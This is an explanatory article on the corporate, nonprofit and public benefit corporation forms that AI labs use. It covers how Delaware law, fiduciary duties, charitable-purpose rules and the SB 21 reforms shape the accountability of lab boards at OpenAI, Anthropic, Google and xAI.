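# Corporations, nonprofits and public benefit corporations as legal forms for AI labs

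## The legal forms and what accountability means

AI labs are organizations that build advanced AI systems. The leading American ones take one of three legal forms, or combine them: the stock corporation, the nonprofit corporation and the public benefit corporation (PBC). The form determines who can own a lab, who chooses its leaders, and who may keep its profits. The choice of form is a matter for lawyers at most businesses, but it has drawn wider attention in AI because two of the largest labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have avoided the ordinary corporate form and say they work for the benefit of humanity. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, trace the labs' choice to a worry that managers who care only about profit will take unsafe shortcuts when those are profitable.

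### Charters, boards and courts

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Founders create one by filing a charter (formally, a certificate of incorporation) with a state government. The charter sets the corporation's purpose and, if there is stock, the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. A board of directors has the final say over the business. It hires and fires the chief executive and approves major decisions such as mergers.

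Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its purpose. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty bars them from using their position to enrich themselves at the corporation's expense.

Founders may incorporate in any state, wherever their offices are, and that state's law governs how the corporation, its directors and its stockholders deal with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but chose Delaware, as most large American companies have. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears the main disputes about directors' duties. Its judges specialize in business cases and decide them without juries. Besides awarding damages, they can, for example, halt a merger before it closes or order a company to hand over its records.

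### The three forms

Stockholders own a stock corporation. They elect its directors, usually with one vote per share, though a charter can give some shares ten votes and others none. The board may pay profits to the stockholders as dividends or reinvest them in the hope of making the shares worth more.

Nobody owns a nonprofit corporation. Its directors typically choose their own successors, although some nonprofits have members who vote. A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it must use the money for the purpose in its charter and may not pay it to the people who control the organization.

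A PBC is a stock corporation whose charter names a public benefit. Stockholders own it, elect its directors and may receive its profits, but directors must balance the stockholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* explains that, in practice, directors of a PBC are free to favor public goals even when that hurts sales or profits.

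A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company and gets no tax break for its public purpose. It is easily confused with California's "nonprofit public benefit corporation," which is a kind of charity.

### Stock and nonstock, state and federal

A Delaware corporation can be a nonprofit. Delaware charters nonprofits and for-profit companies under the same general corporation statute, and its Court of Chancery hears cases about the directors of both. OpenAI's founders set up its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015, with assets "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes, as the law scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur recount in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, the nonprofit remained a Delaware corporation, and the new PBC beneath it was also formed there.

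The main distinction is between stock and nonstock corporations. A stock corporation issues shares, while a nonstock corporation has members, or sometimes only directors. Delaware nonprofits usually take the nonstock form. Other states have their own versions, and Virginia's nonstock corporations, for example, are mostly clubs, rescue squads, churches and charities. But Delaware also allows a nonstock corporation to share profits with its members, in which case it is not a nonprofit.

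A state makes an organization a nonprofit corporation, but the Internal Revenue Service decides whether it is exempt from federal income tax. The usual basis for exempting charities is section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organizations with charitable, scientific, educational or religious purposes, among others. These organizations must not distribute their earnings to insiders, must limit their lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. In exchange, they generally pay no income tax on money from their charitable work, and their donors can deduct gifts.

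Hwang and Lund observe in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that people use the word "nonprofit" for both nonprofit status under state law and federal tax exemption, which hides the fact that an organization can have one without the other. If the IRS revoked a Delaware charity's exemption, the charity would owe tax, but it would still be a Delaware nonprofit and its directors would still owe it the same duties. The IRS enforces the rules for tax exemption, while the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf. More than one state may have an interest, as when the attorneys general of Delaware and California both intervened in OpenAI's reorganization.

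### Why a nonprofit cannot sell equity

A nonprofit is defined by a ban on distributing profits, which lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit may not pass its net earnings to anyone who exercises control over it, whether as a member, officer, director or trustee. Hwang and Lund take this definition from Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar whose 1980 article remains the leading economic account of the form. A nonprofit may still charge for what it does, take in more than it spends and pay its staff a salary, as American nonprofit hospitals do on a very large scale.

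Hansmann explains the ban on nonprofits distributing profits as a protection for buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and may reasonably prefer one whose managers have no owners to enrich. Hwang and Lund think this explains only some nonprofits, since nonprofits also control makers of beer and furniture, which any customer can evaluate. Hansmann's reasoning still applies fairly well to an AI lab whose safety work outsiders cannot inspect.

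But the same ban prevents a nonprofit from raising money by selling stock. A share of stock is a claim on whatever remains after a company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The holder is paid through dividends while the company operates, or through a portion of the assets if it closes, and can sell the share to someone else. Most shares also carry votes. A nonprofit that sold such a share would be promising part of its profits to someone with a say in its control, which the law forbids. It could sell a certificate with no claim on profits, but an investor would have no financial reason to buy it.

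A nonprofit can still raise money through gifts, loans and customers' payments. It can pay interest on a loan because interest is the price of borrowing, not a share in profits, but lenders expect repayment on schedule whether or not the research works out. Donors don't ask for repayment, but they seldom have enough money. OpenAI first hoped to raise its capital from donations, but they fell short. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it roughly $38 million in its early years, according to the figure Ofir and Levine-Schnur cite.

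A nonprofit could not have raised money the way Anthropic did in its initial public offering in November. The company sold part of the offering and existing holders sold the rest, for a total of 1,127,000,000 shares at $83 each, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold about 24 million of those shares, according to the breakdown Anthropic gave when it set the price (Anthropic, 2026). That leaves about $91.6 billion for the company before underwriters' fees.

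A nonprofit can, however, own stock in a company that sells shares to other people. Charitable foundations control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the Swiss watchmaker Rolex this way, and OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large stake in OpenAI's PBC. The ban then applies only to the nonprofit. The PBC may pay dividends to all its stockholders, and outside investors may keep theirs, but the Foundation must use whatever it receives to serve its purpose. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

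### To whom, for what, by what means

Arguments about these forms are usually about which one makes a board "more accountable." That can mean preventing either of two quite different failures, agency costs and mission drift. Agency costs are losses that arise when those who run an organization serve themselves instead of those they should serve. For example, an executive might take an oversized salary or a nicer office, or buy another company mainly to run a bigger one. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose, whether or not the stated purpose changes.

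Misuse of money and drift from the mission can each happen without the other. Directors who take no improper payments may still turn a safety-minded lab into an ordinary software company, and a charity can run an excellent hospital while overpaying its president.

A change in a lab's legal form doesn't show that its conduct changed. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, began as a PBC in Nevada and gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. That removed a legal obligation, but showing mission drift would require evidence that xAI then behaved differently. A lab could also drift just as far from its mission while keeping its PBC charter.

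A board's accountability depends on whom it must answer to, for what, and by what means. The means that matter most here are election, removal, lawsuits and disclosure. Elections happen at set times, but whoever can remove directors doesn't have to wait for the next one. A lawsuit requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Stockholders often have standing to bring a derivative suit, a case on the corporation's behalf against directors or officers who have harmed it. Disclosure doesn't force anyone to change course, but voters and plaintiffs can do little without the information it provides.

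Stockholders in an ordinary corporation have the means to hold its board accountable. They can vote, sue and demand information, and they have a financial reason to do so. Hwang and Lund point out, for example, that excess executive pay is money that stockholders will not receive. But the same financial interest leads stockholders to demand a return, so the board is highly accountable for profit, which is the wrong thing if the concern is harm to the public. Stockholders could vote against a board that delayed a profitable model for safety testing and support one that released it early.

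A nonprofit's directors are responsible for its mission, which is what an outsider worried about AI would want, but few people can hold them to it. There are no stockholders to vote them out. The attorney general is formally responsible for supervising them, but Hwang and Lund write that these offices generally lack the resources and incentives to do it closely. Donors could monitor a charity that depends on them, but many do not pay enough attention. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that nonprofits "may have a severe accountability problem" for this reason.

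A PBC changes what directors must answer for but leaves the voting power with stockholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this achieves little, because a company could use its public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and neither fiduciary duties nor disclosure would do much to stop it. Their argument is about incentives in the standard PBC, and it is weaker where someone other than investors chooses the directors.

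Combining the legal forms does not automatically combine their strengths. Ofir and Levine-Schnur argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that OpenAI's structure escapes the discipline of both. They say the nonprofit lacks the transparency and independent board of a traditional charity, while the company beneath it escapes takeover threats and clear duties to investors. This seems too sweeping for the PBC's board, since the Foundation can appoint and remove its members, and removal is about as strong a means of accountability as exists. The objection applies better to the Foundation's own directors. Investors do not elect them, so the strength of the whole arrangement depends on who can hold them to their mission.

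### The forms in use in December 2026

OpenAI remains a PBC controlled by a nonprofit. Its stock does not trade publicly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it will not go public in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Anthropic is a PBC with publicly traded stock, but its new stockholders do not control its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

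Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary stock corporation. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) lists Alphabet's quarterly net income available to common stockholders as $26.17 billion.

xAI is no longer a separate company. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk announced a further change, to SpaceXSI, in October, as noted by Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. SpaceX is a stock corporation, and a Texas one, so Delaware law does not govern its board.

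SpaceX also shows how narrow accountability to stockholders can be in an ordinary corporation. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Based on the mid-October share counts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B shares carry about 87 percent of the combined votes. The prospectus identified Musk as the holder who would control stockholder decisions, so the board answers largely to its own chairman. This arrangement may change, because SpaceX is evaluating a combination with the carmaker Tesla.

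| Lab | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Who may receive profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the PBC's directors | The PBC's stockholders, including the Foundation, Microsoft and employees |
| Anthropic | PBC | The LTBT elects a majority; the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes for the other seats | Stockholders, though the LTBT's special shares carry no right to profits |
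| Google | Part of Alphabet, a stock corporation | Alphabet's stockholders | Alphabet's stockholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a stock corporation | SpaceX's stockholders, with a majority of seats reserved to Class B | SpaceX's stockholders |

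## What directors are bound to pursue

Most Delaware stock corporations have charters that permit any lawful business, so the charter rarely sets a goal for directors. Their goal comes from fiduciary duty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) describes it as maximizing the corporation's long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. In practice, the board of an AI lab still has a good deal of room to put the public first, because judges seldom look closely at a decision that directors made honestly and with no personal stake in it.

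### Care, loyalty and business judgment

The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and also requires good faith, which means that directors must sincerely try to serve the corporation and its stockholders. A director who knowingly pursues some other goal can therefore breach it even without taking any money. Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse directors from personally paying damages for careless decisions that breach the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

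Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the standard of conduct (what directors should do) from the standard of review (the test a judge applies when someone sues). The usual test is the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Unless the plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision could serve some rational business purpose.

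Judges review directors' decisions more closely in two situations. When directors face a subtle temptation, such as the wish to keep their seats during a takeover, they must show that they acted reasonably. Lawyers call this enhanced scrutiny. When most of the board has an actual conflict of interest in a deal, the directors must usually prove that the deal was entirely fair to the corporation.

Suppose a lab's directors hold back a profitable model for six months of safety tests. They could justify the delay by saying that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, frighten customers and provoke regulators. Under the business judgment rule, a judge would not ask whether six months was too long. McDonnell and Rozenshtein agree that the rule gives safety-minded managers "significant leeway," though they add that other norms and practices still push managers toward profit. The rule would also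 protect a board that honestly considered the matter and released the model after a week of tests.

### How far a stock corporation may favor the public

Directors run into legal trouble when they decline to give any business reason for a decision. Henry Ford, who held 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends in 1916, although the company had a surplus of about $112 million. Ford wanted to cut car prices and build a large new plant, and he talked of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. Two minority stockholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued.

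In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends, reasoning that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But the court refused to stop the company's new plant, saying that judges are not business experts. The decision does not bind Delaware courts. Ford might also have done better by arguing that lower prices would sell more cars.

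Delaware's closest counterpart is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), which concerns the classified-ads site Craigslist. Chancellor Chandler describes a for-profit company that operated largely as a community service, charging only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together held a majority of the shares, and eBay bought 28.4 percent in 2004.

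After eBay launched a rival site in 2007, the two men adopted a "poison pill," a plan that would dilute the holdings of anyone who bought too many shares. They argued it would protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy stock from their heirs.

Chandler canceled the poison pill. He found that the two men had really wanted to punish eBay, and he held that directors may not use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects stockholders' wealth as a goal. He wrote that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least" this duty to stockholders.

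Still, Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge for more ads. He applied enhanced scrutiny to the poison pill, but for ordinary decisions the court accepts any rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He also gave a business reason for the free listings, which drew the users that brokers and employers paid to reach. He added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected. The founders of an AI lab have similar freedom until they sell stock to outsiders.

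A board has the least freedom when it sells the company. In 1985, Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the financier Ron Perelman, tried to buy the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's board resisted, in part by swapping some of the stockholders' shares for notes, a form of debt. As Laster recounts, the bidding rose from $47.50 a share until the board accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm that also promised to support the falling price of the notes. Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and announced that it would top any Forstmann bid.

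The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Revlon* (1986) that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they decided to sell the company, they became "auctioneers" and could not accept a lower price to help noteholders.

*Revlon* does not apply to a company that is staying independent. Its board may consider employees, creditors or the public as long as stockholders also benefit in some rationally related way. So the directors of an AI lab organized as an ordinary stock corporation could turn down every offer and cite the lab's long-term value. If they put the lab up for a cash sale, they could not use a bidder's better safety record to justify accepting a lower price.

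The plaintiff in the 2024 case before Laster, James McRitchie, was a stockholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook. He argued that Meta's directors had to consider the company's externalities, meaning the costs it imposes on others and does not pay for. He pointed out that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose if one company profits by damaging the whole economy. Institutional investors held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares.

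Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of everything else in their portfolios. Under the decision, directors have no duty to reduce externalities, but they are not forbidden to do so. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) defends that distinction and raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording obscures it. Directors also may not knowingly break the law for profit. Doing so is disloyal to the corporation, even if the fine would cost less than the violation earns.

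McRitchie's argument matters for AI because McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard AI safety as "one giant negative externality." Stockholders cannot lose more than they invested, so other people would bear nearly all the losses from a large enough disaster. Laster thinks governments should deal with externalities through regulation, partly because companies could leave Delaware if the state tried to use corporate law instead. Relying on regulation is reasonable for factory pollution, but it is less reassuring for AI if McDonnell and Rozenshtein are right that regulators know much less than the labs and that the research can move abroad.

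Laster also suggests that a stock corporation can write a different aim into its charter, either by narrowing the corporation's purpose or by redefining the directors' duties. On this view, a lab's founders could bind its board to safety without forming a PBC. But Laster did not need the suggestion to decide the case, so later judges are free to reject it.

### The duty to oversee serious risks

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it does not protect a board that never looked at a problem. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, especially violations of law. They can fail by having no such system or by consciously ignoring its warnings, known as red flags. Atkins and Lockwood explain in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that either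 failure breaches the duty of loyalty. A charter therefore cannot excuse the directors from damages.

Stockholders rarely win these cases. Delaware judges have called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, a phrase quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that plaintiffs must show bad faith, not just poor oversight. For example, they could show that directors knew they were not doing their jobs.

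One of the exceptions was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which Chief Justice Strine revived a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak. Three customers died, the company recalled all its products, and it needed emergency financing that heavily diluted its stockholders, according to Mondaq. The plaintiff alleged that inspections had found worsening problems before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board had ever discussed them.

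Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, as the law firm Willkie (2019) notes. Managers reported to the board on general operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court found this inadequate for a risk that was "essential and mission critical" (quoted in JD Supra). The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true or whether the directors owed damages.

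An AI lab resembles Blue Bell in that it depends on one kind of product and a grave safety failure could ruin it. If the lab's board had no safety committee, received no regular reports on its models' dangerous capabilities and never discussed them, a stockholder could make much the same complaint after an accident.

But Blue Bell also had to comply with food safety laws, and the duty of oversight is strongest where a company has legal obligations. Judges are far more reluctant to hold directors liable for taking a lawful business risk that turns out badly. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs about subprime mortgages, because the plaintiffs were in effect objecting to a business decision that had lost money.

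The oversight duty can require a board to learn about dangers, but it does not set how much danger the board may accept. Much therefore depends on what AI law requires. If a statute obliges a lab to test its models or report incidents, directors who knowingly let it break that statute risk liability. If no law forbids a release, directors who read an alarming safety report, discuss it and release the model anyway have probably made a protected business decision.

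Laster's opinion supports this narrow reading. McRitchie also brought an oversight claim, arguing that Meta had no system for tracking the damage it did to diversified investors and that articles in the Wall Street Journal and elsewhere were red flags. The claim failed because Meta's directors owed no duty to protect those investors' other holdings. By the same reasoning, harm to the public should count in an oversight case only if it involves breaking the law or threatens the company itself.

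### The duty to a charitable purpose

The directors of a charity must serve its purpose and do not need to show that doing so will be profitable. However, Delaware judges supervise them much as they supervise directors of for-profit companies. The leading case arose from a family dispute over the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a nonstock corporation set up in 1931. In 1986, the founder's grandson Fred Kirby removed three siblings from the board and replaced them with his wife and children.

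Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and challenged an earlier deal. In 1985 the foundation had exchanged its stock in Alleghany, a company that Fred Kirby chaired, for shares in American Express. All four of the foundation's directors owned large amounts of Alleghany stock, so they had an interest on both sides of the deal. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids trustees to make almost any deal in which they have a personal interest.

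Justice Walsh, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), declined to hold directors of a charitable corporation to the stricter rules of trust law, because someone who endows a corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. Judges will therefore not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's ordinary decisions. When directors have a conflict of interest and no independent committee has approved the deal, they must prove that it was entirely fair, as they would at a for-profit company.

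The exchange passed this test because tax law required the foundation to sell most of its Alleghany shares, other buyers would have demanded a discount, and the foundation's lawyer had obtained the market price. The siblings' removal also stood because they had no financial stake in the foundation, which had suffered no harm.

A charity's directors must pursue a different goal from a company's. Walsh wrote that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." An action that clearly threatens those goals exceeds the charity's powers under its charter, and a court can stop it.

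An AI lab's legal form affects which reasons its board may give for a decision. The directors of a nonprofit lab could withdraw a profitable model or refuse the highest bidder because they thought it best for the mission. They could not justify a dangerous release by its revenue alone. If they tried, it would fall mainly to the attorney general to challenge them.

### When the purpose is to benefit humanity

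A duty to a purpose is hard to breach if the purpose is vague. The Kirby Foundation's charter committed it to "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes," which covers nearly everything a foundation might do. Walsh assessed Fred Kirby's management mostly on financial evidence. Over 23 years the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million, and its annual giving from $200,000 to $8 million. The court did not examine how much good the grants had done.

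OpenAI's founders chose a purpose that is at least as broad. Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, quotes their original goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as ..." Jones sees two aims in OpenAI's mission, making the technology freely available and keeping it safe. The first favors moving quickly and the second favors waiting. A board could defend an early release or a long delay as a benefit to humanity, and a judge would struggle to say that either clearly threatened the purpose.

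Jones recounts that Elon Musk has compared OpenAI to a charity that set out to save the Amazon rainforest and became a lumber company. But it is easier to tell whether a rainforest charity is cutting down trees than whether an AI lab has stopped benefiting humanity.

Even a vague charitable purpose rules out some conduct by a nonprofit's directors. OpenAI's 2015 charter said that the organization did not exist for anyone's private gain. A court could apply that to directors who enriched themselves, and it would not first have to decide what is good for humanity. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty to humanity can bind OpenAI "at all," which goes too far for the nonprofit.

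Ranking the mission above other aims also helps. The agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit company before the 2025 reorganization placed the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, as quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. If directors admitted that they had chosen profit over safety, such a ranking would establish that they had breached their duty. But more careful directors would say that the profit served the mission, and the mission's vagueness would again protect them.

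A charter could be more specific, for instance by requiring outside safety tests before every major release. A court could then check whether the tests had taken place. But a rule written for today's models might make little sense for later ones, which is probably one reason founders prefer broad language.

### Changing the purpose

A stock corporation can change its purpose without court approval. The board proposes an amendment to the charter, and it passes if holders of a majority of the voting shares approve, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Most companies can change direction without an amendment because their charters allow any lawful business. A lab with such a charter could close its safety team and start selling advertising software. A commitment to safety written into the charter would last only as long as the board, or enough stockholders to block an amendment, wanted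 to keep it.

The wording of a charity's charter can be even easier to change, because the directors of a Delaware nonstock corporation can generally amend it themselves unless the charter gives members a vote. But the assets the charity already holds must stay in charitable use whatever the amended charter says, because donors gave them for that use.

The lock applies to the value of the assets, so a charity may sell a building, or a whole business, if it gets a fair price and keeps the proceeds in charitable use. Walsh reasoned similarly about the Kirby Foundation, holding that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value had not substantially affected the foundation's purpose. When nonprofit Blue Cross health insurers became for-profit companies, regulators in several states had them transfer their value to new charitable foundations.

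A charity may need a court's permission to use its assets for a substantially different purpose. The traditional procedure is called cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible." The charity must show that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable, unlawful or, in many states, wasteful. Showing that a different use would earn more money is not enough. The attorney general can oppose the request. If the judge agrees to a change, the new purpose should stay close to the old one. Courts developed cy pres for charitable trusts, and states differ on how strictly they apply it to corporations, particularly to gifts made without conditions.

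A board with a broad purpose can often avoid this procedure, because it can change what the organization does while arguing that its purpose has not changed. OpenAI did not need a new charitable purpose for its 2025 reorganization. Not For Private Gain welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop any plan to adopt one, but still objected that the directors of the new PBC would by default have to balance the mission against stockholders' returns, while the old structure had put the mission first. The nonprofit could keep both its purpose and the value of its assets while the people running the lab took on a weaker duty.

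## Who can enforce directors' duties

Suppose the chief executive of an AI lab owns most of a data-center company. The lab's board agrees to pay that company $2 billion for computing capacity that competitors sell for $1.5 billion, and cancels a round of safety tests to help cover the cost. The chief executive has probably breached the duty of loyalty whether the lab is a stock corporation or a nonprofit. But the legal form determines who can find out about the deal, who can challenge it, and whether anyone can object to the canceled tests.

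### Records and derivative suits

A stockholder who suspects such a deal would usually start by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. They need some evidence for their suspicion, but not proof. If the company refuses, they can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. The plaintiff in the Blue Bell ice cream case got the board's minutes this way, and the lack of food safety discussion in them became central to his complaint.

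The lab lost the $500 million, so its board would normally decide whether to sue over it. A stockholder who brings a derivative suit instead must have owned stock when the board approved the deal and must keep it during the case. Any money recovered goes to the lab.

The main obstacle is the demand requirement, under which a stockholder must first ask the board to sue or explain in detail why asking would be futile. Asking is usually a mistake, because the business judgment rule protects a board that refuses. Under a test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, demand is futile if at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. A director is disqualified if they gained personally from the alleged misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. On a nine-member board, the plaintiff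 would have to show this for five directors, generally before getting emails or testimony.

Even then, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

Small stockholders still sue because their lawyers work for a share of any recovery. Richard Tornetta owned nine shares of Tesla when he challenged Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, worth as much as $56 billion. The Court of Chancery canceled the package in January 2024. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy, and awarded $1 in damages instead.

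The stockholder in the data-center example would have much more trouble suing over the canceled safety tests. If no law required the tests, canceling them was a business decision, and a judge would probably defer to it. The stockholder could use the cancellation as evidence that the directors were hiding something, but the claim itself would be about money.

### Elections, takeovers and securities law

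Stockholders can also replace the directors without proving a breach. Most Delaware corporations hold elections every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove a director between elections, unless the charter staggers the directors' terms. A large fund could vote against the whole board because it disliked the data-center deal or thought the lab spent too much on safety.

A takeover is a cruder remedy. If bad management lowers the share price, a buyer can offer stockholders more than the market price, take control and install new directors. The board can resist with a poison pill, so a hostile buyer often has to win a board election too. Neither a takeover nor a board election works against someone who holds most of the votes.

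A nonprofit has no shares for a hostile bidder to buy. In February 2025, Musk and several investors offered $97.5 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors rejected the offer, and Musk could not take it to stockholders instead because the nonprofit had none.

Federal securities rules also require a publicly traded lab to report a deal of more than $120,000 in which its chief executive has a material interest. If the lab hid the data-center contract, the Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a case, and investors who bought shares at an inflated price could sue for their losses. These rules now cover Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, and SpaceX, which files quarterly reports with the Commission. OpenAI is still private, so its investors rely mostly on their contracts for information, although the ban on securities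 fraud also covers private companies.

Securities law can sometimes apply to a lab's safety practices. A lab that told investors it tested every model and then secretly stopped testing would risk a fraud case. But the case would be about what investors paid for their shares, and the lab could avoid it by announcing that it had stopped the tests.

### What SB 21 changed

Delaware weakened two of these tools in March 2025 by enacting Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Some companies had moved to other states or were threatening to, and lawmakers wanted to keep the rest. The law firm Potter Anderson, which later defended SB 21 for the state, mentions the franchise fees Delaware collects from the companies it charters.

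SB 21 limits the records a stockholder can inspect. The inspection statute previously did not define "books and records," and judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when there were few formal records. The statute now lists mainly formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, materials given to the board, recent financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. A stockholder must describe the purpose and the records sought with "reasonable particularity," and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

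A judge can order a substitute if a company has no minutes. To get anything else, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. In the data-center example, the minutes might record only that the board discussed and approved the contract. Emails in which the chief executive pressed directors to ignore a cheaper bid would be much harder to get. Stockholders can obtain emails once a lawsuit is well under way, but they may need them to reach that stage.

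The other change protects deals with controlling stockholders. In a 2024 case involving Match Group, the dating-app company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that courts must fully review such a deal for fairness unless both independent directors and the other stockholders had approved it. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents SB 21 partly as a response to that ruling. Under SB 21, one of the two approvals is enough, unless the controller is buying out the other stockholders and taking the company private.

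Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that under SB 21, directors, officers and controlling stockholders face neither damages nor a court order undoing a deal if it has the right approval. A committee of at least two disinterested directors can give that approval if the committee is informed and acts in good faith. SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors and generally does not treat someone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling stockholder.

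So if the chief executive in the example controlled the lab, the data-center contract might be safe once two independent directors had studied and approved it. The directors couldn't knowingly approve an inflated price, but if they relied in good faith on a consultant who badly overestimated the market price, no judge would ask whether $2 billion was fair.

Soon after the law passed, Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets in a deal with its controlling stockholder, as Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* recounts. He argued that the law's new protections took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery. The protections also applied to deals made before the law passed, unless a case was already pending or finished by February 17, 2025, and Rutledge argued that this wiped out claims stockholders already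 had.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The two questions before the court, set out in Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, both concerned the protections for conflicted deals. The ruling therefore did not address the new limits on records.

Stockholders can still sue without a government official's permission, specialist judges hear their cases, and lawyers will work for a share of the winnings. That is more than most charities' supporters have. But SB 21 weakens the claim that corporate enforcement is stronger, especially where a founder controls the company. Other stockholders there cannot outvote the founder or sell control to someone else, so a lawsuit was their main protection.

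Small shareholders may not find it easier to sue directors outside Delaware. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has allowed public corporations to bar derivative suits by anyone holding less than 3 percent of the shares. Richard Tornetta, who challenged Elon Musk's Tesla pay package in Delaware, held nine shares, far below that threshold.

### Who watches a charity

If the lab were a nonprofit, the main enforcer would be the state attorney general, who can demand records, sue to recover the $500 million and ask a court to remove directors. The attorney general could also object to the canceled safety tests if the charter committed the lab to safety. No stockholder has an equivalent claim. However, an attorney general might not bring such a case, and nobody can force one to.

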